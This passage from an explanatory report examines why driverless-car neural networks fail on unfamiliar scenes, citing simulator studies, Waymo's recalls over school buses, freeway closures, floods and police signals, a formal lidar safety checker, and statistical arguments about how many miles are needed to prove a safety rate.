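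Shift is especially harmful when a network has learned a misleading cue. If every set of roadworks in the training data has a warning sign, the network may learn to change lanes when it sees a sign, rather than when something blocks the lane. Both rules produce the same path on every training example, so they have the same average error. They lead to different paths only when a crew forgets the sign, and a network that relies on the sign may then stay in the blocked lane.

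*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven trained driving models on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained a familiar scene and the other an altered version of it. The altered scenes cut the models' success rate by an average of 22.8%. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's true state completed 95% of the altered routes, so almost all of them were possible.

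The individual failures show which cues the models relied on. PlanT 2.0, which received the exact position of every object, passed a set of roadworks perfectly but scored zero when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, depended on the sign instead. In another scene, a wall blocked the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road printed on it. The four best models all drove into it, including the one with lidar. The models coped far better when they had to slow down for something that looked different from usual, which reduced their combined scores by only 7%. Their scores fell by 54% when they needed unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting behind people walking in the road.

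More ordinary hazards also caused trouble. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models, LEAD and SimLingo, on 75 routes through roadworks, 10 with jaywalkers and 15 with pedestrians or workers hidden from view. LEAD hit something on 43% of the routes and SimLingo on 45%. Most of their red-light violations happened in clear daylight. In one scene, a child ran into the road on a stormy night. LEAD had 1.2 seconds to react after the child came into view. It braked, then accelerated again and hit the child at 21 km/h. SimLingo had 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 36 km/h. An attentive person could hardly have reacted in 0.65 seconds either, but might have approached more slowly.

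A car's own steering can also cause distribution shift. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on simple turns in simulators built from real recordings. The usual test starts from a moment in a human's drive and scores the model's plan for the next four seconds. Four of the models succeeded in 86–95% of turns on that test. When the models had to keep driving from wherever their own steering had put them, all six averaged 36%. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100% of the time.

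Neural networks perform unevenly because small errors compound. Few human drivers enter a junction pointing slightly the wrong way, so the training data contain little guidance on how to recover. Turning the car 4 degrees towards a model's weaker side at the entrance made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Correcting the models' plans by a degree or two fixed about half of the failed turns.

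| Test | Model | Success in the easier condition | Success in the harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fail2Drive* (familiar, then altered scenes) | TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| *Fail2Drive* | SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| *Safe2Drive* (standard routes, then hazards) | LEAD | 82.1% | 37.0% |
| *Safe2Drive* | SimLingo | 67.3% | 48.0% |
| *LaWanle* (planning turns, then driving them) | Four models | 86–95% | 9–68% |

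*Fail2Drive* isolates the effect of novelty best because its routes are matched. The standard routes in the *Safe2Drive* comparison differ in more than the hazards, so harder roads may explain some of the drop. All three studies tested research models in simulators. Commercial robotaxis complete tens of thousands of rides a day, which they could not do if they failed a third of their turns. The experiments therefore show that these weaknesses exist and how they arise, but not how often they occur in commercial cars.

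### Confidence that stays high

Uneven performance would matter less if a network's confidence fell whenever it was likely to be wrong, because the car could then slow down or stop. Mammen and colleagues tested this with five vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by adding the effects of glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens to street scenes. Under glare, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 42.1% to 29.5% on one set of questions, while the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence barely changed, from about 92% in clear pictures to 93% in glare.

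The researchers also checked whether an uncertainty score could separate wrong answers from right ones. For questions based on the French driving-theory test, they calculated how often a wrong answer received a higher score than a right one. Chance would give 50%, and the results for the five models ranged from 49% to 57%, even on undamaged pictures.

One cause is that a network can answer without using the picture. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o multiple-choice questions about what other road users were doing. It got 59.0% right with the pictures and 59.5% with black images instead, while people got 93.3% with the pictures. In the dataset behind the test, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next move, so a model could score well by always giving that answer. The researchers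 rebalanced the questions for that reason. Most models mentioned that an image was damaged only if the question brought it up. GPT-4o is now an old model, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a cause that is not limited to one model, which is that the usual training and tests reward a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance.

### From perception to prediction to planning

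In a *modular* design, separate programs handle each step of driving. Perception identifies the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path. A mistake in one step gives the next step wrong information to work from.

Two crashes of Cruise robotaxis show how this happens. In March 2023, a Cruise car drove into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had used the dimensions of a normal bus to estimate where this one ended, and had rejected lidar data that located the bus correctly, so the planner used a false position. In June 2022, another Cruise car began a left turn across traffic. Its path was feasible, but halfway through the turn it predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car braked and stopped in the intersection, where the Prius hit it. Cummings used the left-turn crash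 to argue that such systems lack judgement when information is uncertain, and the bus crash to argue that companies must keep their models up to date.

Even with perfect perception, a driving model could still plan badly. In *Fail2Drive*, the driving model TransFuser++ correctly identified a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed. Perception errors can also be harmless. The same model sometimes misjudged the angle of a parked car but still steered round it.

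*Lost in the Grid* (2026) measured how errors in perception affect prediction, though in board puzzles, not on roads. When a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, received the board as a picture instead of text, its accuracy at locating the player fell from 83% to 23%, and its accuracy at predicting the result of a move fell from 81% to 50%. Of its wrong predictions from pictures, 78% also gave the wrong starting position, so much of its apparent difficulty with prediction came from misreading the board.

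An *end-to-end* design uses one network to turn sensor data directly into a path. Engineers train the whole network together, so the part that chooses the path can avoid some errors by using details that a modular system would drop between stages. For instance, a planner that receives only the label "bus" can't take into account that this bus looked unusually long. However, errors are harder to trace than in a modular system because engineers have fewer intermediate results to inspect. The distinction isn't strict, since TransFuser++ is end-to-end but also reports the objects it detects. The experiments give no reason to think that either design eliminates uneven performance.

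### The case made by Cummings and Marcus

Cummings argues that nobody can list in advance the ways these systems will fail. Her main example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models, and cars from many other makers did it too. Experts had not predicted the problem and could not explain it. Cummings wants regulators to set operating boundaries for these systems, not ban them. This fits her argument, because regulators who can't predict failures can still limit where they happen.

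In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the real world produces an endless supply of "edge cases", circumstances so unusual that the training data contain little or nothing like them. One of his examples is a robotaxi that got stuck in wet concrete. A person who has never seen a parade can still work out that it is best to stop and wait with so many people about. Marcus thinks a system that relies on memorised examples can't reason this way, and that more data will not fix the problem because something new always turns up.

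Driverless cars could still become safe enough even though, as Marcus says, they will never stop encountering new situations. In the two-city example, the total risk depends on how often unusual situations arise and how often the car fails in them, and both can fall without reaching zero. A car that reliably stops for a crowd does not have to understand a parade. Some of the unsolved problems have also eased. Marcus named snow and rain in 2016, but by 2023 he accepted that they had become less of an obstacle. He also wrote that nobody had worked out how to build a driverless car that could handle edge cases, and since then thousands of cars have gone into service with nobody in the driver's seat.

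The experiments support the narrower claim that networks often lack a general rule such as "if in doubt, stop". The *Fail2Drive* models mostly kept following their lane when they encountered something new. Waymo withdrew from freeways after its cars drove into construction zones, which suggests that commercial systems still have similar gaps.

### More data, larger models and simulation

More driving helps most with situations that are moderately rare. Something that happens once in 10 million miles would appear about 20 times in 200 million miles of driving, which provides few examples to learn from. A fleet would need to drive a billion miles to collect 100 examples.

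Larger models trained on text and pictures from the internet might fill the gap, because that data includes parades, wet concrete and crocodiles. The evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that extra datasets clearly helped models built on language models but brought only minor gains for another common design. In *Fail2Drive*, however, SimLingo, which builds on a small vision-language model, had a larger drop in performance on the altered scenes than most of its rivals. When there were pedestrians on the road ahead, it often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. Much larger models would probably do better, judging by the progress of general models in 2026, but they would also have to run fast enough for the car to brake in time.

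Simulation can supply rare scenes without endangering anyone. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a method that searches for scenes likely to make a particular driving model fail, then trains the model further on them. It also cites a test that shows the need for such training, in which dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles raised collision rates as much as 26-fold over a standard test.

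The best evidence that simulation works comes from *LaWanle*. Gao and colleagues took a lane-keeping model not designed for such turns and trained 5% of its parameters. Training on recorded drives raised its pass rate from 19% to 51%. Letting it drive in simulation, with corrections for the positions it got into, raised the rate to 76%. The gains carried over to two other simulators, where the rate rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Extra training on recovering from deliberate nudges taught the model to do so, but it did not improve normal turns in any of the simulators compared with a model trained equally long without nudges. Simulation is thus a well-supported remedy for weaknesses that engineers have identified, but it is less help with those nobody has imagined, because a person or program has to generate the scene.

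### Lidar, radar and warnings of uncertainty

Lidar and radar can supply information that cameras lose in darkness or bad weather. In *Safe2Drive*, SimLingo, which uses only cameras, hit fixed objects on 18% of routes on clear days and 48% on stormy nights. LEAD, which also uses lidar and radar, hit them on 26% of routes on clear days and 21% on stormy nights. The two models differ in more than their sensors, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to the sensors. LEAD's overall collision rate was also almost as high as SimLingo's.

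Extra sensors help only if the software uses what they detect. Lidar could detect both the wall with the printed road and the bus that the Cruise car hit. Different sensors also tend to miss some of the same objects, which further limits the benefit.

A measure of the network's own uncertainty would be even more valuable, because the car could slow down before making a mistake. For now, this remedy has the least evidence behind it. Mammen and colleagues tested a method that focuses a model on the relevant parts of an image. It raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others, and higher accuracy did not always come with more trustworthy confidence estimates. The models were small and were answering questions, not driving, so a commercial system may do better. It can also use other warning signs, such as conflicting readings from two sensors.

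### A separate checker

Engineers can also leave the network as it is and add a simpler program that blocks dangerous actions. The Boeing 777 uses the same idea. It runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one, based on the 747's simpler control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) explains why a useful checker is harder to build for cars. The checker must be simple enough for engineers to prove correct, step in only when there is real danger, and catch most dangers. To tell a snowflake from a motorcycle, it needs good perception, which usually means a neural network. Nobody can then prove the checker correct, and there isn't even a precise statement of what correct perception would be.

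Their solution is to make the main software prove its case. Before driving on, it must submit a "certificate", a selection of lidar readings that show a clear road. Each reading is evidence of empty space, because the laser pulse travelled to that point without hitting anything. The checker then tests three things:

1. No reading is closer than the car's stopping distance.
2. The readings span the full width and height of the lane.
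3. The gaps between neighbouring readings are small.

If all three conditions hold, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps can be within stopping distance. The main software may leave out snowflakes, but if it wrongly leaves out a fallen branch, the certificate has a hole and the checker rejects it.

The checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software it checked, and the researchers proved it correct. They tested it on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. It accepted the road with confetti and rejected the one with hidden cables. The mathematical guarantee is solid, but the road test was very small, and the guarantee covers less than a driver needs. The checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock and can miss a tall, thin object. It also stops the car whenever the main software fails to produce a good certificate, even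 on an empty road.

In principle, such a check would have caught the error behind the Cruise bus crash, because software that ignored the readings from the bus would have left a large gap in its certificate. It would not have prevented the left-turn crash, in which the Cruise vehicle wrongly predicted how another car would move, and stopped. Stopping is also how a checker responds to uncertainty.

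## Road situations that driverless cars have repeatedly got wrong

In simulators, driving models often fail when one detail of a familiar scene changes. Waymo's commercial cars have made similar mistakes on public roads. Between September 2025 and November 2026, they drove past stopped school buses, into closed freeway lanes and into floodwater, and one pulled away while a police officer was still holding traffic.

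Each problem led to a recall. In a robotaxi recall, the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and then usually sends the cars new software instead of taking them to a garage. Waymo's recall filings are the best evidence on these failures because they give dates, counts and often a cause, but Waymo writes them itself and decides which incidents belong to a defect.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side, is out. A federal investigation began in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove round the front of such a bus and along its whole left side, past the stop arm, while students were getting off on the right. Waymo's fleet was then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA (2025) thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

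Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. It lists 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November, or about one for every 1.2 million miles, and none of the cars hit anyone.

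Waymo sent out a software fix for illegal school bus passing between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 cars in December. The company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district reported five more violations in November and asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district described a car that moved off while a student was still in the road.

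The correction took 12 days to reach every car, so the old software could explain some of the November violations but not the later ones. Austin's count had reached 20 by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, took up another case from January. At least one later violation also involved a remote adviser's error.

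In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether a recall repair was adequate. Most of the school bus violations had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The repair may have removed the one fault that Waymo had found, but it did not end the violations, and NHTSA has yet to establish what caused the later ones.

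Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is better evidence than it may seem, because at two million miles a week and the citation rate of autumn 2025, the fleet would have received about 35 citations between the end of March and the query. That estimate covers about 21 school weeks and leaves out 11 weeks of summer holidays. But citations also depend on somebody noticing the violation. The first known violation, on 22 September 2025, drew no citation, and Waymo discovered it through its own monitoring. Waymo would answer NHTSA's question more directly by giving a count of illegal passes from that monitoring.

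Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses. Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall, but the filing gives no figure. To check whether the software does better than human drivers, outsiders would need the number of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered, for both Waymo's cars and people.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. By April 2026, its cars were driving into closed lanes. The table draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed in June 2026. For recall 26E086, filed that November, it uses accounts by Rivers and the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong (*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*).

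| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway rides, then recalled 3,871 cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entered closed lanes | Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
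| 9 November | Three more entered lanes closed off with cones | Waymo added restrictions, then stopped freeway rides everywhere and recalled 4,488 cars |

Waymo said that in the spring incidents, some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and others gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second problem resembles the school-bus fault, because in both the cars put a sensible aim ahead of a more important rule.

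A Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a freeway construction zone in May. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Slade said that the car sped up despite the signs and lights, and that police chased it. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

The June software fix improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote advisers do more to help a car that had entered one. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June, and all of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

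The next incidents in the filings date from October, about 14 weeks after the return. According to Tiền Phong, eight cars misread lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, and three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 cases. The fleet was making about half a million trips a week, so this was roughly one incident in 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must have been higher, because most of Waymo's service areas had no freeway rides.

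California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. It also noted that these incidents came after restrictions and repairs that had followed earlier ones in May, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported. The department acted even though there had been no collisions, since a worker in a closed lane relies on traffic staying out of it.

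The department cited two incidents. Three Waymos entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear the road ahead. The Waymo briefly used the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Mack Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalled that a traffic break confused him at first but that he stayed behind the police. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame entry to 5 November. Accounts of the recall filing date three similar entries to 9 November, so it is unclear whether they are the same event.

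Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them. To get California's ban lifted, it must show the state that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Until then it is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. At the end of November it still had no fix for the software.

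### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, and the flood washed it off the road. Sixteen days earlier, a crew had pulled another empty Waymo out of high water in the same city, according to Traffic Technology Today.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads, but does not explain why the software did this. Waymo's designers may have wanted to avoid unnecessary stops, which are dangerous on a fast road, but the company has not confirmed that.

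Waymo first narrowed the cars' operational design domain. On the day of the accident, it began keeping them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This did not change how the software responded to water, and in May NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to amend its report to describe the actual repair. Later that month, Waymo paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets despite the restrictions.

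By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Cars encounter storms less often than ordinary traffic, so the fix will get less testing than the rest of the software. A company can limit this danger by watching the forecast, but only if it can tell which roads will flood.

### Police directing traffic by hand

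On 8 May 2026 a police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward without being waved on and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The software had interpreted the signal correctly but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo has identified no other collision with this cause. It updated the fleet between mid-September and 6 November, and filed the recall on 19 November, the same day as the recall for closed lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) attributes part of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

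When a mistake has caused one known collision in a year of heavy driving, a month without a reported repeat is weak evidence that the repair worked. The update also may not help the car respond correctly to other improvised instructions. Austin police have described Waymos that failed to recognise funeral processions and drove into areas the police had closed, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of Fast Company's review of city records. San Francisco, where a blackout had stranded many of the cars, now keeps them away from large events. The mayor's office considers them good in ordinary conditions but unreliable in unusual ones.

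### A clear road that is closed to traffic

In most of these incidents, the road ahead was open or looked open. The lane beside a school bus is often empty, as are long stretches of a coned-off freeway lane, and the intersection with the officer had apparently cleared. Driving on was wrong because of a rule or a signal or, in the flood, because of a danger that doesn't look like an obstacle. A simple checker that uses lidar to confirm empty space would probably have approved many of these manoeuvres.

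These were mainly failures of planning and memory, so better sensors alone would not have solved the problem either. The cars often stopped or slowed for the school buses, the San Antonio car detected the water, and the car at the intersection obeyed the officer at first. Similarly, the simulated car correctly identified a vehicle blocking its lane but still planned to continue at full speed.

The San Antonio car detected trouble and continued, which weakens the common defence that a driverless car that handles some situations badly is acceptable if it stops when it detects trouble. Remote advisers can also give only limited help, because nothing prompts a car to request advice when it calculates that it should move out of a bus's way. A watchful person in the driver's seat could have braked in either case.

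The freeway incidents also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 in the table happening on three days (five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November). When one human driver misreads a closure, the next may read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake until the company intervenes. Similarly, two neural networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same pictures. However, one successful update corrects all the cars.

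### Why a repair is hard to verify

Showing that a rare mistake has been fixed takes a long time. Waymo filed the school-bus recall about three weeks after the last car had received the correction. In that time the fleet drove between six and seven million miles, enough to expect five or six citations at the old rate. Having no citations over that distance would have suggested an improvement, but not how large it was.

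Suppose the company wanted to show that the correction had made citations at least ten times rarer, or at most one per 12 million miles. If citations occur independently and at a constant rate, a fleet with exactly that rate has an e^(−m/12) chance of driving *m* million miles without one. This chance falls to 5% at about 36 million miles. At two million miles a week, the fleet would need 18 weeks without a citation before the company could make the claim with 95% confidence.

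A repair for closed freeway lanes may also miss some kinds of closure, because each kind has different cues. The April cars missed signs at ramps, the May cars drove between cones, and the autumn cars also misread closures by patrol cars and construction vehicles. *Fail2Drive* showed that a driving model can handle roadworks well until one cue is missing. Fourteen weeks of apparently successful freeway driving did not show that the June repair covered every kind of closure.

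A driverless car's software keeps changing after a fault is fixed, and updates can introduce new faults. The school-bus fault appeared when an update meant to improve predictions interacted with a feature that had previously been harmless. Waymo therefore has to repeat its old tests with every release and test combinations of features as well as each change. A good record with one version is useful evidence about the next but doesn't guarantee how it will perform.

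### How much weight the cases can bear

These incidents suggest that driving software performs unevenly, but they do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall, because they leave out the millions of trips on which nothing went wrong. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

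Few of the incidents led to a collision. Waymo noted in its school-bus filing that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That reduces the danger, but the rule against passing exists partly because children may step out from places where a driver cannot see them. NHTSA (2026) recorded that in January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. No stopped school bus was involved, but the case shows why the ability to avoid visible people does not replace the duty to wait.

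Looking only at repeated failures also makes repairs seem less effective than they are. Waymo earlier issued recalls over misjudged towed vehicles, a utility pole, and 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. Waymo said software updates had resolved these problems, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions*. The recalls since December 2025 described here don't involve those objects, which is modest evidence that some repairs last.

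There is less evidence of repeated errors by other companies' cars. Cruise's crashes with a bus and an oncoming Prius show that its cars also made prediction mistakes, but the two errors were different. Federal regulators reviewed how Tesla's robotaxis behaved in school zones in October 2026, and opened an investigation into its Cybercab one day after the launch in Austin. The investigation does not itself establish a defect. Tesla says on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, and did not respond to questions from Texas Public Radio.

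Most of the cases involve Waymo, partly because it drives the most and publishes the most. In May 2025 it was the only developer whose safety data the public could download and check, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. A short list of failures at a smaller or more secretive company is therefore weak evidence of better software. If Tesla's robotaxis had a fault that appeared on average once in 10 million miles, there would be about a 37% chance of it not appearing in their first 10 million.

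## What crash records show about driverless cars and human drivers

To compare driverless cars with human drivers, researchers need to know how many crashes each group has had and how many miles it has driven. A few million miles are enough for a useful comparison of minor crashes, but even hundreds of millions may be too few to compare deaths, which are much rarer.

### How many miles it takes to prove a rate

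If a car fails at a constant rate of λ per mile, and each mile is independent of the others, its chance of driving N miles without a failure is (1 − λ)^N, or about e^(−λN) when λ is small. This chance falls to 5% when λN = ln 20, or about 3. A car with a failure rate above 3/N would therefore have less than a 5% chance of driving N miles without a failure, so an engineer whose car does so can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/N.

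In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this rule to road deaths. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

N = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover that distance in about 16 months, but its fleet is that large only because it put the cars into service first.

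The 275 million miles figure applies only if nobody dies. Each death raises the mileage needed to show, with the same confidence, that the car is no deadlier than human drivers.

| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the death rate | Miles needed to rule out the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/N | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/N | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/N | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75/N | 711 million |

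Small improvements are much harder to prove than large ones. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement. At 4 million miles a week, that would take over 50 years. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have an 87% chance of demonstrating an improvement within 578 million miles, because it would probably have two deaths or fewer over that distance.

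### Prior evidence and new software

Besides mileage, a company usually has evidence from simulations, and it may have simple safety systems that engineers can check by conventional methods. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked out how much such evidence is worth. In their example, the engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than a human driver and are 90% sure, before any road testing, that they have built one. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that belief, that a car that misses the goal is just slightly worse than a human driver.

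The prior odds that the car meets its goal are 9 to 1. Every mile without a death favours the safer possibility a little, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1:

9 × e^((1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) × N) = 19, so N ≈ 69 million miles

If the engineers are only 10% sure at the start, the same calculation gives 476 million miles. At 50% it gives 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. Prior evidence can cut the required mileage by three quarters, but the engineers have to justify their confidence, which Zhao and colleagues call an unsolved problem for systems built on machine learning. Deaths also raise the required mileage sharply under this method, because they are much more likely with an ordinary car than with one that meets the goal. After 43 deaths, the engineers would need 79 billion miles to support a claim that takes 5 billion by RAND's method.

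One of Zhao's co-authors, Lorenzo Strigini, still defended RAND's conclusion in December 2025. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he argued that the conclusion is right if distance driven without an accident is the only evidence of safety.

All these calculations also assume that the car stays the same, but Waymo's cars change with each software release. Zhao and colleagues point out that the latest version could be much worse even after a good trend over past ones. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, go further and argue that changing a single line of the planning software means starting the count of miles again. That seems too strict, since two successive versions share most of their code and probably most of their behaviour. But Waymo's school-bus fault came with an update, so miles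 driven by an old version should count for less than miles driven by the current one.

### Mobileye's alternative to counting miles

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors work for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and automated driving systems. They think the public will accept driverless cars only if the cars are 1,000 times safer than human drivers, with one death per billion hours of driving. A billion hours at 30 mph is 30 billion miles, but showing that death rate with 95% confidence would take 90 billion miles without a death, by the 3/N rule. A company could also collect easy miles on empty roads. Simulated miles don't solve the problem, because proving that a simulator predicts how people will react to new software is as hard as proving the software safe.

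Mobileye instead proposes that a car should follow rules that engineers can prove it obeys:

1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Drive more cautiously where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

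Each rule has a mathematical version. For the first, suppose that a car at speed *v* follows another at speed *u*. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as *B*, while the rear car accelerates at *a* for a response time *t* and then brakes at only *b*. The smallest safe gap is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B

If both cars are travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 52 metres. A car that keeps this gap, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, will never hit the car in front as long as the assumptions hold. Stricter assumptions would make the car safer but less useful. If the front car were assumed to be able to stop instantly, the gap would have to be 105 metres, and other drivers would keep filling it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set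 the assumed values.

The proof covers the car's decisions but not its perception. Mobileye would test perception with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, assuming that the car's sensor systems fail independently. That assumption is weak because cameras and lidar often miss the same objects. The rules also concern collisions, so a car can drive into an empty closed lane without breaking them until it encounters a worker there. Formal rules help prevent known kinds of crash, but only road records can show whether the whole car works.

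### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes the largest crash record for driverless cars, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For each kind of crash, the company gives the number avoided and the percentage reduction compared with human drivers, so readers can calculate the underlying counts. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82.12%. Human drivers would therefore have had 841 / 0.8212 = 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had 183.

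| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
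| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

These counts include crashes that other people caused. With only three serious crashes, chance matters a good deal, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, would be 85% below the human figure. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if it has obtained a police report, so the true count could be slightly higher. Three more serious crashes would put Waymo 90% below the human figure instead of 95%.

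Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more frequent in dense city centres. They also multiply the injury figure by 1.47 (1 / 0.68) to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to the benchmark would fall from 82% to 74%. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such adjustment.

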